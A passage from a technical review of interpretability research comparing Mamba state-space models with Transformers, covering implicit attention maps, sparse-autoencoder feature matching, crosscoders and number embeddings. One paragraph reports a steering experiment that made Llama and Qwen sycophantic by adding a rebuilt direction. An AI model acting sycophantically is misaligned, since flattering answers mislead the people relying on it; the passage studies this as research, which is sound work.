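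The example also shows a limitation of Mamba, which sets its gates before any later query appears. Token 1 has half the weight of token 2 in row 2 (0.5 against 1) and again in row 3 (0.9 against 1.8). No choice of $c_3$ could change that ratio, because the decay $a_2$ applies to token 1 in every later row. An attention head could put nearly all its weight on token 1 at the third token, even if it had given token 1 almost none at the second.

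A larger state loosens this constraint by allowing blocks of $M$ to have higher rank. In any block whose rows correspond to later tokens and whose columns correspond to earlier ones, information passes from the columns to the rows only through the $N$ numbers of the state in between. The block is therefore the product of a matrix with $N$ columns and a matrix with $N$ rows, so it has at most $N$ linearly independent rows. Dao and Gu show that the matrices an SSM with state size $N$ can produce are exactly those with this property, which is called $N$-semiseparability.

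In a Mamba-1 channel with 16 numbers in its state, any block of weights connecting later tokens to earlier ones has rank at most 16. If each of the last 100 tokens in a text has to retrieve a different one of the first 100, the block needs rank 100. Softmax attention avoids this limit because exponentiating a low-rank matrix of scores can produce a full-rank matrix of weights. The limit applies to each channel separately, and a layer has many channels with different decays, so the limit alone doesn't determine how much a whole Mamba model can recall.

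$M$ covers only the SSM inside the layer. A map of $M$ therefore omits the short convolution, which makes column $s$ represent a blend of neighbouring tokens, and the output gate, which can shrink a whole row to nearly zero.

### Maps of the whole layer

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to cover these parts. A convolution is already a matrix multiplication, which can be written $F$. The output gate multiplies each position by a number, so it is a diagonal matrix $G$. The SiLU function looks like an obstacle, but $\text{SiLU}(v)$ equals $v$ times $\text{sigmoid}(v)$, where the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so it becomes another diagonal matrix $S$. For each channel, the path through the layer is then

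$$H = G\,M\,S\,F$$

Mamba-2's normalisation adds one more diagonal matrix in front. On the same image test, rollout with $H$ lowered the area for the most important pixels from 18.8 to 12.8 and raised the area for the least important from 41.9 to 50.0. The gains over the older maps were about 2 per cent on one measure and 10 to 13 per cent on another when language models of 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters were tested on a set of science questions.

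Zimerman and colleagues also measured what each part contributes by comparing the region a map highlights with the true outline of the object in a picture. The overlap score was 62.5 for the full matrix and 53.2 for the SSM alone. Leaving out only the convolution gave 50.6, lower than for the SSM alone, and leaving out only the gate gave 55.8. Leaving out the activation function barely changed the score (62.4). So a map of $M$ alone misses a good part of what the layer does, at least in vision models.

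One approximation remains, because $H$ treats the entries of $S$ as fixed even though they depend on the convolved input, which mixes up to four tokens. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, ran into this problem when they tried to split each output into one vector per input token, as researchers do for attention. SiLU does not distribute over sums: $\text{SiLU}(2)$ is 1.76, while $\text{SiLU}(1) + \text{SiLU}(1)$ is 1.46. Of the several approximations they tried, the crudest worked best, which was to apply SiLU to each token's share separately and add the results.

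The error is large enough to matter. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model, it grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso instead removed this SiLU and trained the model further, the decomposition became exact and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard score). This suggests that the rest of the model can make up for most of what the nonlinearity contributes, though the decomposition is exact only for the retrained model.

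They tested the maps on tasks where the right pattern seemed clear. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so a good map should show a diagonal line linking each copied token to its source. For Mamba-2, average precision (1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 with the older hidden attention to 0.86 with the best version of LaTIM. For Mamba-1, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.47. In German-to-English translation, they compared the maps with human word alignments. The error rate fell from about 0.85 to between 0.44 and 0.52, taking the best layer for each method. MambaLRP, a rival method for Mamba-1 that traces relevance backwards through the whole network, came close at 0.47 to 0.50.

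These tests are circular in a way that matters for comparing architectures, because they count a map as faithful when it looks the way attention would, with each output tied to its matching source. If Mamba copied or translated in some other way, an accurate map would score badly. The pixel tests avoid this problem because they measure the effect of removing inputs.

Researchers also still use the original maps. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden attention matrices in each layer, reduced them to one weight per token, and used those weights to combine the layer's states into a summary vector. They used these summaries to choose directions to amplify. Amplifying them improved benchmark scores by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven SSMs. The result is practical, but it is weak support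 for the maps, because averaging signed matrices lets positive and negative weights cancel, and the procedure did not narrow the choice much in Mamba-130M, where it selected 668 of 768 directions.

### From shared algebra to shared mechanism

Having such a matrix does little to distinguish Mamba from other architectures. Zimerman and colleagues point out that one can linearise the token-mixing step of any architecture, and they write down similar matrices for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent designs. A more informative similarity to Transformers is that Mamba's matrix changes with the input, whereas Ali and colleagues show that the matrices of older SSMs such as S4 are the same for every text. However, models that share this property may still compute quite different things.

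*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) has the most direct evidence on whether trained networks use the shared form. It gives explicit parameter settings at which a gated recurrent network computes linear attention. Linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates learned this construction in training, and on linear regression problems they learned an attention-based algorithm for learning from examples in the prompt. LSTMs can also express the construction, but only in a very specific configuration, and they did not learn it in training. The experiments cover only attention without softmax on synthetic tasks, so they don't show what Mamba learns from text.

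Dao and Gu's experiments suggest that the two kinds of layer benefit from different designs. Transformers often save memory by sharing keys and values across several heads, whereas Mamba shares keys and queries but keeps the values separate. In SSMs of about 126 million parameters with equal total state, Mamba's pattern reached a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.62 for the Transformer pattern. Attempts to bring the SSM closer to softmax gained almost nothing, with perplexities from 11.57 to 12.21 depending on the approximation. Those approximations came from models without a decay mask, though, so their failure may be weak evidence. In a 48-layer model, replacing six Mamba-2 layers with attention lowered perplexity from 8.60 to 8.26, better than a pure Transformer's 8.68. If the layers were interchangeable, a mixture should not beat both pure models. Dao and Gu suspect that the attention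 layers take over the retrieval of earlier tokens.

The matrix is most useful for comparing the two architectures. Bick and colleagues use it to treat both Llama's attention heads and Mamba's channels as "mixing heads", which let them look for gather and aggregate heads in both models. The blurring they found in the SSMs' heads is a property of the learned weights, and nobody could have predicted its extent from the algebra alone.

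The choice of matrix can also determine what such a comparison finds. In Arora and colleagues' small Mamba models, the short convolution usually links a key to its neighbour, so someone who compared only $M$ with a Transformer's attention would look for that step in the wrong part of the layer.

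## Whether the two learn the same features

The algebra of a Mamba layer does not determine what a trained model represents. Wang and colleagues and Nagaraj and colleagues studied this directly. Both groups applied SAEs to the residual streams of a Mamba model and a Pythia Transformer, then searched for pairs of features that fire (have a strength above zero) on the same tokens. Only Wang and colleagues measured how much overlap arises by chance and how much is lost when the random seed alone changes, so their result is more informative than Nagaraj and colleagues' report that 99.98 per cent of features are aligned.

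### Matching features by when they fire

Researchers can compare the directions of features in two SAEs if both come from the same model, but not if one comes from Pythia and the other from Mamba. Both models have a residual stream of 768 numbers, but the 200th number in one has no particular relation to the 200th number in the other, because each model learned its own coordinates in training. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M do split text into the same tokens, and both were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Researchers can therefore run both on one passage, record how strongly every feature fires at every token, and compare the records.

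Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. That makes 294,912 Pythia features and 589,824 Mamba features. They ran 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, a public text collection, through both models. For each Pythia feature $i$ they computed the Pearson correlation with every Mamba feature $j$ in every layer, and kept the highest:

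$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - \mu_i)(m_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $p_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features at a token, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation, and the average runs over the million tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Pearson correlation depends on how strongly features fire as well as when. Suppose two rare features fire on exactly the same tokens. On half of these tokens the first has strength 3 and the second has strength 1, and on the other half the strengths are reversed. Their correlation is only about 0.6. A middling score can therefore mean that two features share only some of their tokens, or that they fire on all the same tokens but at different strengths.

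Taking the best of 589,824 candidates also inflates the score, since a few candidates will correlate by luck. To measure this, Wang and colleagues repeated the search 16 times with a random SAE of the same size and sparsity in place of Mamba's. They estimated that a random SAE's average best match would exceed 0.196 less than 1 per cent of the time.

A score below 1 also needs a baseline, because even two very similar models would not score 1. For baselines, Wang and colleagues searched for each Pythia feature in a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia. Mamba differs from the original Pythia in all the accidental ways that the second Pythia does, and also in architecture. The drop from the second Pythia's score to Mamba's is therefore an estimate of how much the architecture adds to the difference between the models.

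### How much the architecture changes

On average, the best match for a Pythia feature scored 0.681 in Mamba, 0.725 in the second Pythia, and 0.806 in the second set of SAEs on the same Pythia. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score is therefore not due to Mamba. Retraining the SAE lowers the score by 0.194, retraining the Transformer lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95.

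Averages could hide large losses for particular features, so Wang and colleagues also compared the matches for each feature. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. For 90 per cent, the Mamba score minus the Pythia score was between −0.23 and 0.07, so some features match clearly worse in Mamba.

These figures come from the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. In an October 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues gave higher ones: 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for the second Pythia and 0.81 for the second SAEs, with over 30 per cent of features above 0.95. The preprint used a different text collection, OpenWebText, which the published version keeps as one of several checks. The preprint also reported almost no similarity between individual neurons, but the published version reports some. Pythia's MLP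 neurons have an average best match of 0.291 among Mamba's activations after the SiLU function, against 0.078 by chance. Neurons therefore correspond slightly across the two architectures, but SAE features correspond much more. Over 55 per cent of features exceed 0.7, while fewer than 15 per cent of neurons exceed 0.4.

The checks varied the text, the SAE and the size of the models. The last column below is the difference between the second Pythia's score and Mamba's.

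| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Second SAEs | Cost of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| SAEs with 49,152 features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

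A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token instead of using the standard penalty on feature activity. The scores vary by up to 0.17 between settings, but the difference in architecture lowers them only slightly in every setting. The drop is largest for the largest models. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign that the drop shrinks with scale.

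Matching features also tend to be at similar relative depths. A feature from layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 most often has its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. The exception is Pythia's final layer, where Wang and colleagues suspect their SAE was poor.

Searching in the opposite direction, for each Mamba feature's best match in Pythia, gives a higher average of 0.74. This exceeds the two Pythias' scores with each other in either direction (0.72 and 0.71). Mamba is unlikely to resemble Pythia more than another Pythia does, and Wang and colleagues attribute the result to Mamba's larger proportion of simple features, which are easy to match. Consistent with this, Mamba's first seven layers mostly match Pythia's first three, whereas depth alone would predict that only Mamba's first six would. A better baseline for the 0.74 would be the score between two Mambas trained from different seeds.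 Wang and colleagues used only a second Pythia as a baseline, so it is hard to say how close Mamba's features come to their best possible score.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, another recurrent model, and describe the results as consistent, though the scores are noticeably lower. Pythia's features have an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, which puts the drop attributed to this architecture at about 0.115, more than twice that for Mamba. RWKV's features score 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggest that the SAE training or some unknown factor may be responsible, and they decline to conclude that Mamba is closer to a Transformer than RWKV is. The scores do not neatly separate attention models from recurrent ones, since Mamba's features find slightly better matches in Pythia (0.74) than in RWKV (0.71).

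### Why the closest matches are the least informative

The features that correlate almost perfectly across the two models are nearly all single-token features. A feature for the phrase "more or less", in layer 6 of Pythia and layer 12 of Mamba, has a correlation of 0.83. At a correlation of 0.355, a Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and hymns, pairs with a Mamba feature for longer words related to books, videos and events. Below about 0.2, most features fire on text with no recognisable pattern.

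The pair with a correlation of 0.355 could be two versions of one concept with different emphases, or two concepts that happen to overlap. Wang and colleagues say they failed to identify any feature specific to one architecture because correlation can't distinguish these cases. Their method is good at confirming that two features are alike, but a low score is weak evidence that the other model lacks a feature.

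To test the link with complexity, they had GPT-4o read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and grade the feature from simple to complex. Simpler features had better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. Between two SAEs trained on the same Pythia, the link was weaker, and the simplest features matched slightly worse than those one grade more complex. This suggests that complex features are harder to match mainly because the models were trained separately, since retraining only the SAE produces a weaker effect. The grades are rough, though. When human experts graded 64 of the same features, GPT-4o's grades accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in theirs.

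The averages probably give simple features too much weight. Information in the residual stream tends to persist from layer to layer, so one feature for commas can appear in many of Pythia's 12 dictionaries, and the average counts it each time.

The features that matter most for comparing architectures are those that depend on earlier text, such as a feature for a name that has already appeared in the passage. These features can match poorly even when the average match is high. Complexity is an imperfect proxy for this dependence, because a feature can be complex without depending on anything far back. A direct test would remove all but the last few tokens of a passage, identify the features that stop firing, and report their matches separately. Wang and colleagues did not split their results this way.

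### The 99.98 per cent figure

Nagaraj and colleagues compared the same Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M, a smaller Transformer with six layers. They took the middle layer of each and ran 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia through both models. For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 features, and for Mamba they trained their own with 12,288.

They discarded the strengths and kept only whether each feature fired. Their measure of similarity was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does:

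$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

Here $M$ and $P$ are the sets of tokens on which the Mamba feature and the Pythia feature fire. Two features that always fire together have a Jaccard score of 1 whatever their strengths, as would the pair in the earlier example, whose correlation is 0.6. The disadvantage is that weak activations count as much as strong ones.

A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia scored above 0.35. Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 were aligned. Two others scored between 0.28 and 0.35, and one scored below 0.25.

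Every score lay between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues set the categories after seeing this range, and they acknowledge that the cut-offs only describe their data. But "aligned" is too strong a word for a score of 0.35. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens and share 52 of them score $52/148 = 0.351$, which is enough to count as aligned. Even the highest-scoring pair in the study fires together on only about 41 per cent of the tokens where either one fires. With a threshold of 0.5, the share counted as aligned would have been zero instead of 99.98 per cent.

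The lack of a chance baseline is more serious. If two unrelated features fire on shares $p$ and $q$ of all tokens, their expected score is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens have an expected intersection over union of about $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$, close to the threshold. If each fires on 1 per cent of tokens, the figure is 0.005. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each feature's mean, so unrelated features score about zero however often they fire.

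Whether a score of 0.35 is meaningful therefore depends on how often the features fire, which Nagaraj and colleagues do not report. SAE features normally fire rarely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features of a GPT-2 SAE that reliably reappeared in other training runs fired on an average of 0.44 per cent of tokens. At that rate, the chance score would be about 0.002, and 0.35 would be far above it.

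The spread of the scores makes this reading hard to accept. In the study by Wang and colleagues, best matches ranged from near 0 to near 1, and single-token features scored highest. A comma feature in Mamba should match a comma feature in Pythia with a score close to 1, but no score in the study by Nagaraj and colleagues exceeds 0.412, and almost all fall between 0.35 and that maximum.

Features that fire very often would explain this. The chance formula rises with $q$, so a search for the best match favours the Pythia features that fire on the most tokens. Against a Pythia feature that always fires, a Mamba feature's score equals its own firing rate, so one that fires on 38 per cent of tokens scores 0.38, whatever it represents. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. One could shift one model's record by several thousand tokens, so that every feature keeps its firing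 rate but no longer lines up with the text, and run the whole search again. If the scores stay near 0.38, the alignment was chance. Nagaraj and colleagues propose a baseline of random feature pairs for future work, but that baseline would be too low, because the reported scores are the best of 32,768 attempts.

Nagaraj and colleagues were most interested in the few features below the threshold. One fires on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. The researchers suggest that Mamba needs such markers to reset its state because it cannot look back at earlier text. A third feature fires on times in tables, web-address slashes, hyphens in school grades and capital letters inside foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia fires only on the line break after a time in a table. The researchers take this as a hint that a fixed-size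 state forces Mamba to combine unrelated bits of formatting.

No intervention supports either idea, and there is a simpler explanation than the second. The Mamba dictionary is less than half the size of Pythia's, so each of its features has to cover more. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the case as a hypothesis. If the "External links" feature is as specific as they describe, it fires rarely, so its score of 0.34 would be far above chance and may be one of the better matches in the study.

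### Whether SAE features are real units of the model

Both studies assume that SAE features belong to the model and are not by-products of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave good reason to doubt this. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and then paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the overall similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect it and the directions that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

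Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained from different random seeds on one of Pythia-160M's MLPs, shared 42 per cent of their features. On an MLP of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features shared 30 per cent. Adding more seeds reduced the proportion of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

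This instability lowers every score, but it doesn't seem to create or hide much of a difference between Pythia and Mamba. The low figures come from TopK SAEs, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly used the standard kind with a penalty on feature strengths, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. More importantly, Wang and colleagues measured the instability on the same scale as the other scores by training a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia. When they switched to TopK, the score between two SAEs on one model fell from 0.806 to 0.726, as Paulo and Belrose's findings would predict, but the drop in score due to the architecture hardly changed (0.037 against 0.044).

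Gerasimov and colleagues have since shown that the instability varies widely between features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured the share of other runs in which a direction similar to each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in almost none. In SAEs trained with the standard penalty, 76 to 81 per cent of features were stable and fewer than 1 per cent unstable, though these SAEs reproduced the activations less accurately.

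The unstable features also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings.

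This can be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that single-token features match best across models. A feature for a type of phrase may reappear every time someone trains an SAE on GPT-2 and still have only a loose counterpart in another network.

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy nearly the same subspace (the set of all vectors one can build from a group of directions) in every run. Different SAEs seem to divide this subspace into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. They placed 20 of 100 features in a shared two-dimensional plane, and the SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features within it. So when a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, Mamba may still contain the same information, which its SAE has divided into different features. In such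 cases, comparing groups of features would be a fairer test than comparing single features.

SAEs can also find plausible features in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Transformers with random weights and found that automatic methods could still produce convincing descriptions of the features. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same in a randomly initialised GPT-2, but they also found that the proportion of features that were stable across seeds collapsed in the random network. Stability across seeds is therefore a useful check even when the descriptions are convincing.

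The point about random networks matters for Mamba because the features that match best include those for individual tokens. A network with random weights still gives every token its own vector, so an SAE trained on it can find such features. An untrained Transformer and an untrained Mamba with the same tokenizer might therefore have many matching features. The random baseline of Wang and colleagues doesn't exclude this, since it replaces the SAE and not the network. Neither matching study ran its search on untrained models, which would show how much of the 0.681 comes from learning from the same text and how much is present before training because both models read the same tokens.

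### One dictionary for two models

Matching separate dictionaries after the fact has an obvious alternative, which is to train a single dictionary on both models at once. A crosscoder does this. It takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two models on the same token, computes one set of feature strengths from both, and reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own directions:

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W^A x^A + W^B x^B\big)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

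In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe, the TopK step keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, and training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Because each feature has a direction in both models, no one has to search for pairs. The lengths of the two directions indicate where the feature belongs:

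$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct only model A, a value near 0 means it helps reconstruct only model B, and a value near 0.5 means it helps reconstruct both.

This design is biased towards shared features because only a limited number of features can be active at once. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, while a feature exclusive to one model takes up the same space and reduces the error only for that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder they trained learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

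Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report what they regard as the same bias in a comparison of two small language models, an ordinary Transformer and a mixture of experts (a Transformer that sends each token through only some of its MLPs). A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They conclude that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common.

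That conclusion is less secure than the one from artificial data. The two models were trained separately from scratch, so they had no common coordinates, and a feature both had learned could easily point in unrelated directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken build this into their simulation by applying a random transformation to one model's vectors. Wang and colleagues expect crosscoders to make the opposite error, splitting one concept into two supposedly exclusive features when the models respond most strongly to different examples of it, just as correlation gives such pairs a low score.

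To counter the bias towards sharing, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A feature reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so it can't become shared during training. This variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, recovered more of the exclusive concepts in the artificial data than the standard design did, but it also usually produced more false alarms. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, as is likely for real language models.

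Jiralerspong and Bricken then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5 per cent of the features for each model. Qwen's reserved features included one for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect when transferred to the other model. The Qwen feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, and the Llama feature in two. However, most of the supposedly exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screening, followed by causal tests.

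The variant can help find which features differ between two architectures, but the number of exclusive features it reports is weak evidence of how much the models share, because the researcher chooses that number in advance. A feature counts as exclusive when it is a direction in one model with no direct linear counterpart in the other, though the other model may still represent the same concept in some other way.

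All of these comparisons involve only Transformers, despite the word "cross-architecture". No one appears to have published a crosscoder for a Transformer and an SSM yet. Pythia and Mamba would be convenient subjects because they already use the same tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to align the tokens of Llama and Qwen, which split text differently. Layer $l$ also tends to match layer $2l$, which would help researchers choose which layers to pair.

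Such a crosscoder would make it possible to test whether matched features have similar effects on what the models write, while correlation shows only that they fire on the same tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and rebuilt it in Qwen from the features the two models shared. Adding the rebuilt direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. Researchers could run the same test on Pythia and Mamba by rebuilding a Pythia direction in Mamba from their shared features and checking whether it has a similar effect.

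## Similarity that comes from the training data

A Transformer and Mamba trained on the same text would be somewhat similar even if their computations had nothing in common, because both learn which words are frequent and which words appear together. An unknown share of the matches between SAE features in Pythia and Mamba comes from this. Researchers have tried to find out how much similarity the text alone can produce by comparing models with simple word statistics throughout training, and by altering the training text to see which features still appear.

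### The same phases of training

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models, six each of Pythia, Mamba-1 and RWKV. All used the same tokenizer, and models with the same random seed trained on the same text in the same order. They also included published Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. At each checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability the model assigned to about 78,000 words, each in a different sentence absent from the training data.

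They then tried to predict these log-probabilities from three heuristics. The first is the word's overall frequency in the training text. The second is its 5-gram probability, or how often the word follows the four words before it. If the five-word sequence never occurs in the training text, the estimate drops the earliest word and multiplies the result by 0.4. The third is semantic similarity, the cosine similarity between a fixed vector for the word and the average of the vectors for the words before it.

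A linear regression on the three heuristics shows the same phases in the same order in every model, though their timing varies. At first the weight on frequency rises sharply, along with the weight on similarity, while the 5-gram weight stays at or slightly below zero. Then the weight on frequency falls and the 5-gram weight rises. Finally, all three weights level off.

At the peak of the first phase, when a model has learned little beyond how common each word is, the heuristics explain 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then drops, but it never falls below half after the earliest steps. The log-probabilities from Pythia, Mamba and RWKV correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 to the last, step 4,000, which is more informative for comparing the architectures.

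Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive factor in these phases. This is convincing for early training, but their Mamba models were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the published Pythia models. Each test word also appears in a single sentence, so the test doesn't require recall over a long text.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models in *LLMs on the Line* (2025). They plotted each model's loss (its prediction error) on one collection of text against its loss on other collections and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, the points for each training set lay close to a smooth curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while replacing Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba hardly moved it. So if a Llama and a Mamba model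 were trained on the same text and reached the same loss, their losses on other text and on benchmark answers will probably be similar.

This result is about behaviour on ordinary benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU. The Transformer and Mamba-2 models that Lahoti and colleagues trained also had nearly equal benchmark averages, but their scores on extracting information from documents differed by about 35 points.

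### Shapes that follow from word counts

The training text can also determine the geometry of a model's representations. In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The derivation starts from a matrix whose entry for each pair of words is approximately the same log ratio of probabilities as in the idealised case of Huh and colleagues. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which have no attention or recurrence, learn vectors built from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

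In real text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the number of months between them. April relates to May much as October relates to November. Each row of the $12 \times 12$ block for the months is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sines and cosines. The leading pair gives month $j$ the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

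up to a scale factor, which is a circle. The same reasoning predicts a rippled curve for historical years, which do not wrap around.

The circle remains even after every sentence that mentions two months is removed. Many other words vary with the time of year, and each month's relation to those words is enough to place it on the circle. Karkada and colleagues confirmed their predictions in word embeddings and Transformer language models. They did not test an SSM, but a circle of months in Mamba would be weak evidence that it shares a mechanism with Transformers, since word2vec also produces the circle.

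### Fourier spikes in the vectors for numbers

Numbers have allowed the most careful separation of what the text supplies from what the network adds. Fu and colleagues, whose distinction between spectral and geometric convergence came up earlier, study the token embedding $e(n)$ of each number $n$ from 0 to 999. This is the vector that enters the residual stream before any layer has acted on it. To look for repeating patterns, they apply a Fourier transform along the sequence of numbers:

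$$F_\nu = \frac{e(0) + e(1)\,z + e(2)\,z^2 + \dots + e(999)\,z^{999}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N = 1000$, and $z = \exp(-2\pi i \nu)$, whose successive powers circle the origin once every $1/\nu$ numbers. If the embeddings contain a component with period $1/\nu$, the terms reinforce each other and $\lVert F_\nu \rVert^2$ is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. A spike at period 10 means that $\lVert F_\nu \rVert^2$ is much higher at $\nu = 1/10$ than at neighbouring frequencies.

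Every system examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the SSMs Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM (a modern recurrent network), and the classical word vectors GloVe and FastText. The raw counts mentioned earlier have the same spikes, because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 or 203.

### Why a spike does not make the last digit readable

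A model could use this periodicity if it could extract $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from the embedding. For $T = 10$, this is the last digit. A linear probe tests for this by computing one weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and choosing the remainder with the largest sum.

Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of all numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Fu and colleagues prove that

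$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}, \qquad \Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T} \rVert^2$$

$\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics. It measures how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the numbers within each group scatter.

To show that the scatter can ruin the probe, they write each number as $n = r + mT$, so that 437 has $r = 7$ and $m = 43$ when $T = 10$, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

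$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

Take $A = 1$. With $B = 0.001$, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and a probe can easily separate them from the rest. With $B = 10$, the embedding is simply the number itself. The group averages are exactly as far apart as before, so $\Phi_{10}$ is unchanged, but the last digits now run from 0 to 9 again and again along the line. A linear probe can cut a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, and any long interval contains all ten digits about equally often. Its accuracy is therefore at most

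$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-1}{N} = 0.1 + 0.009 = 10.9\%$$

This works only if the embedding is one-dimensional. If $Ar$ and $Bm$ lay in different directions, a probe could ignore $Bm$. The theorem also concerns the amount of power at a period, which may not appear as a visible peak. When $B = 10$, the power at neighbouring frequencies has also grown, so a plot would show no spike. The evidence that a probe can fail even when spikes are visible comes from the raw counts and a trained LSTM.

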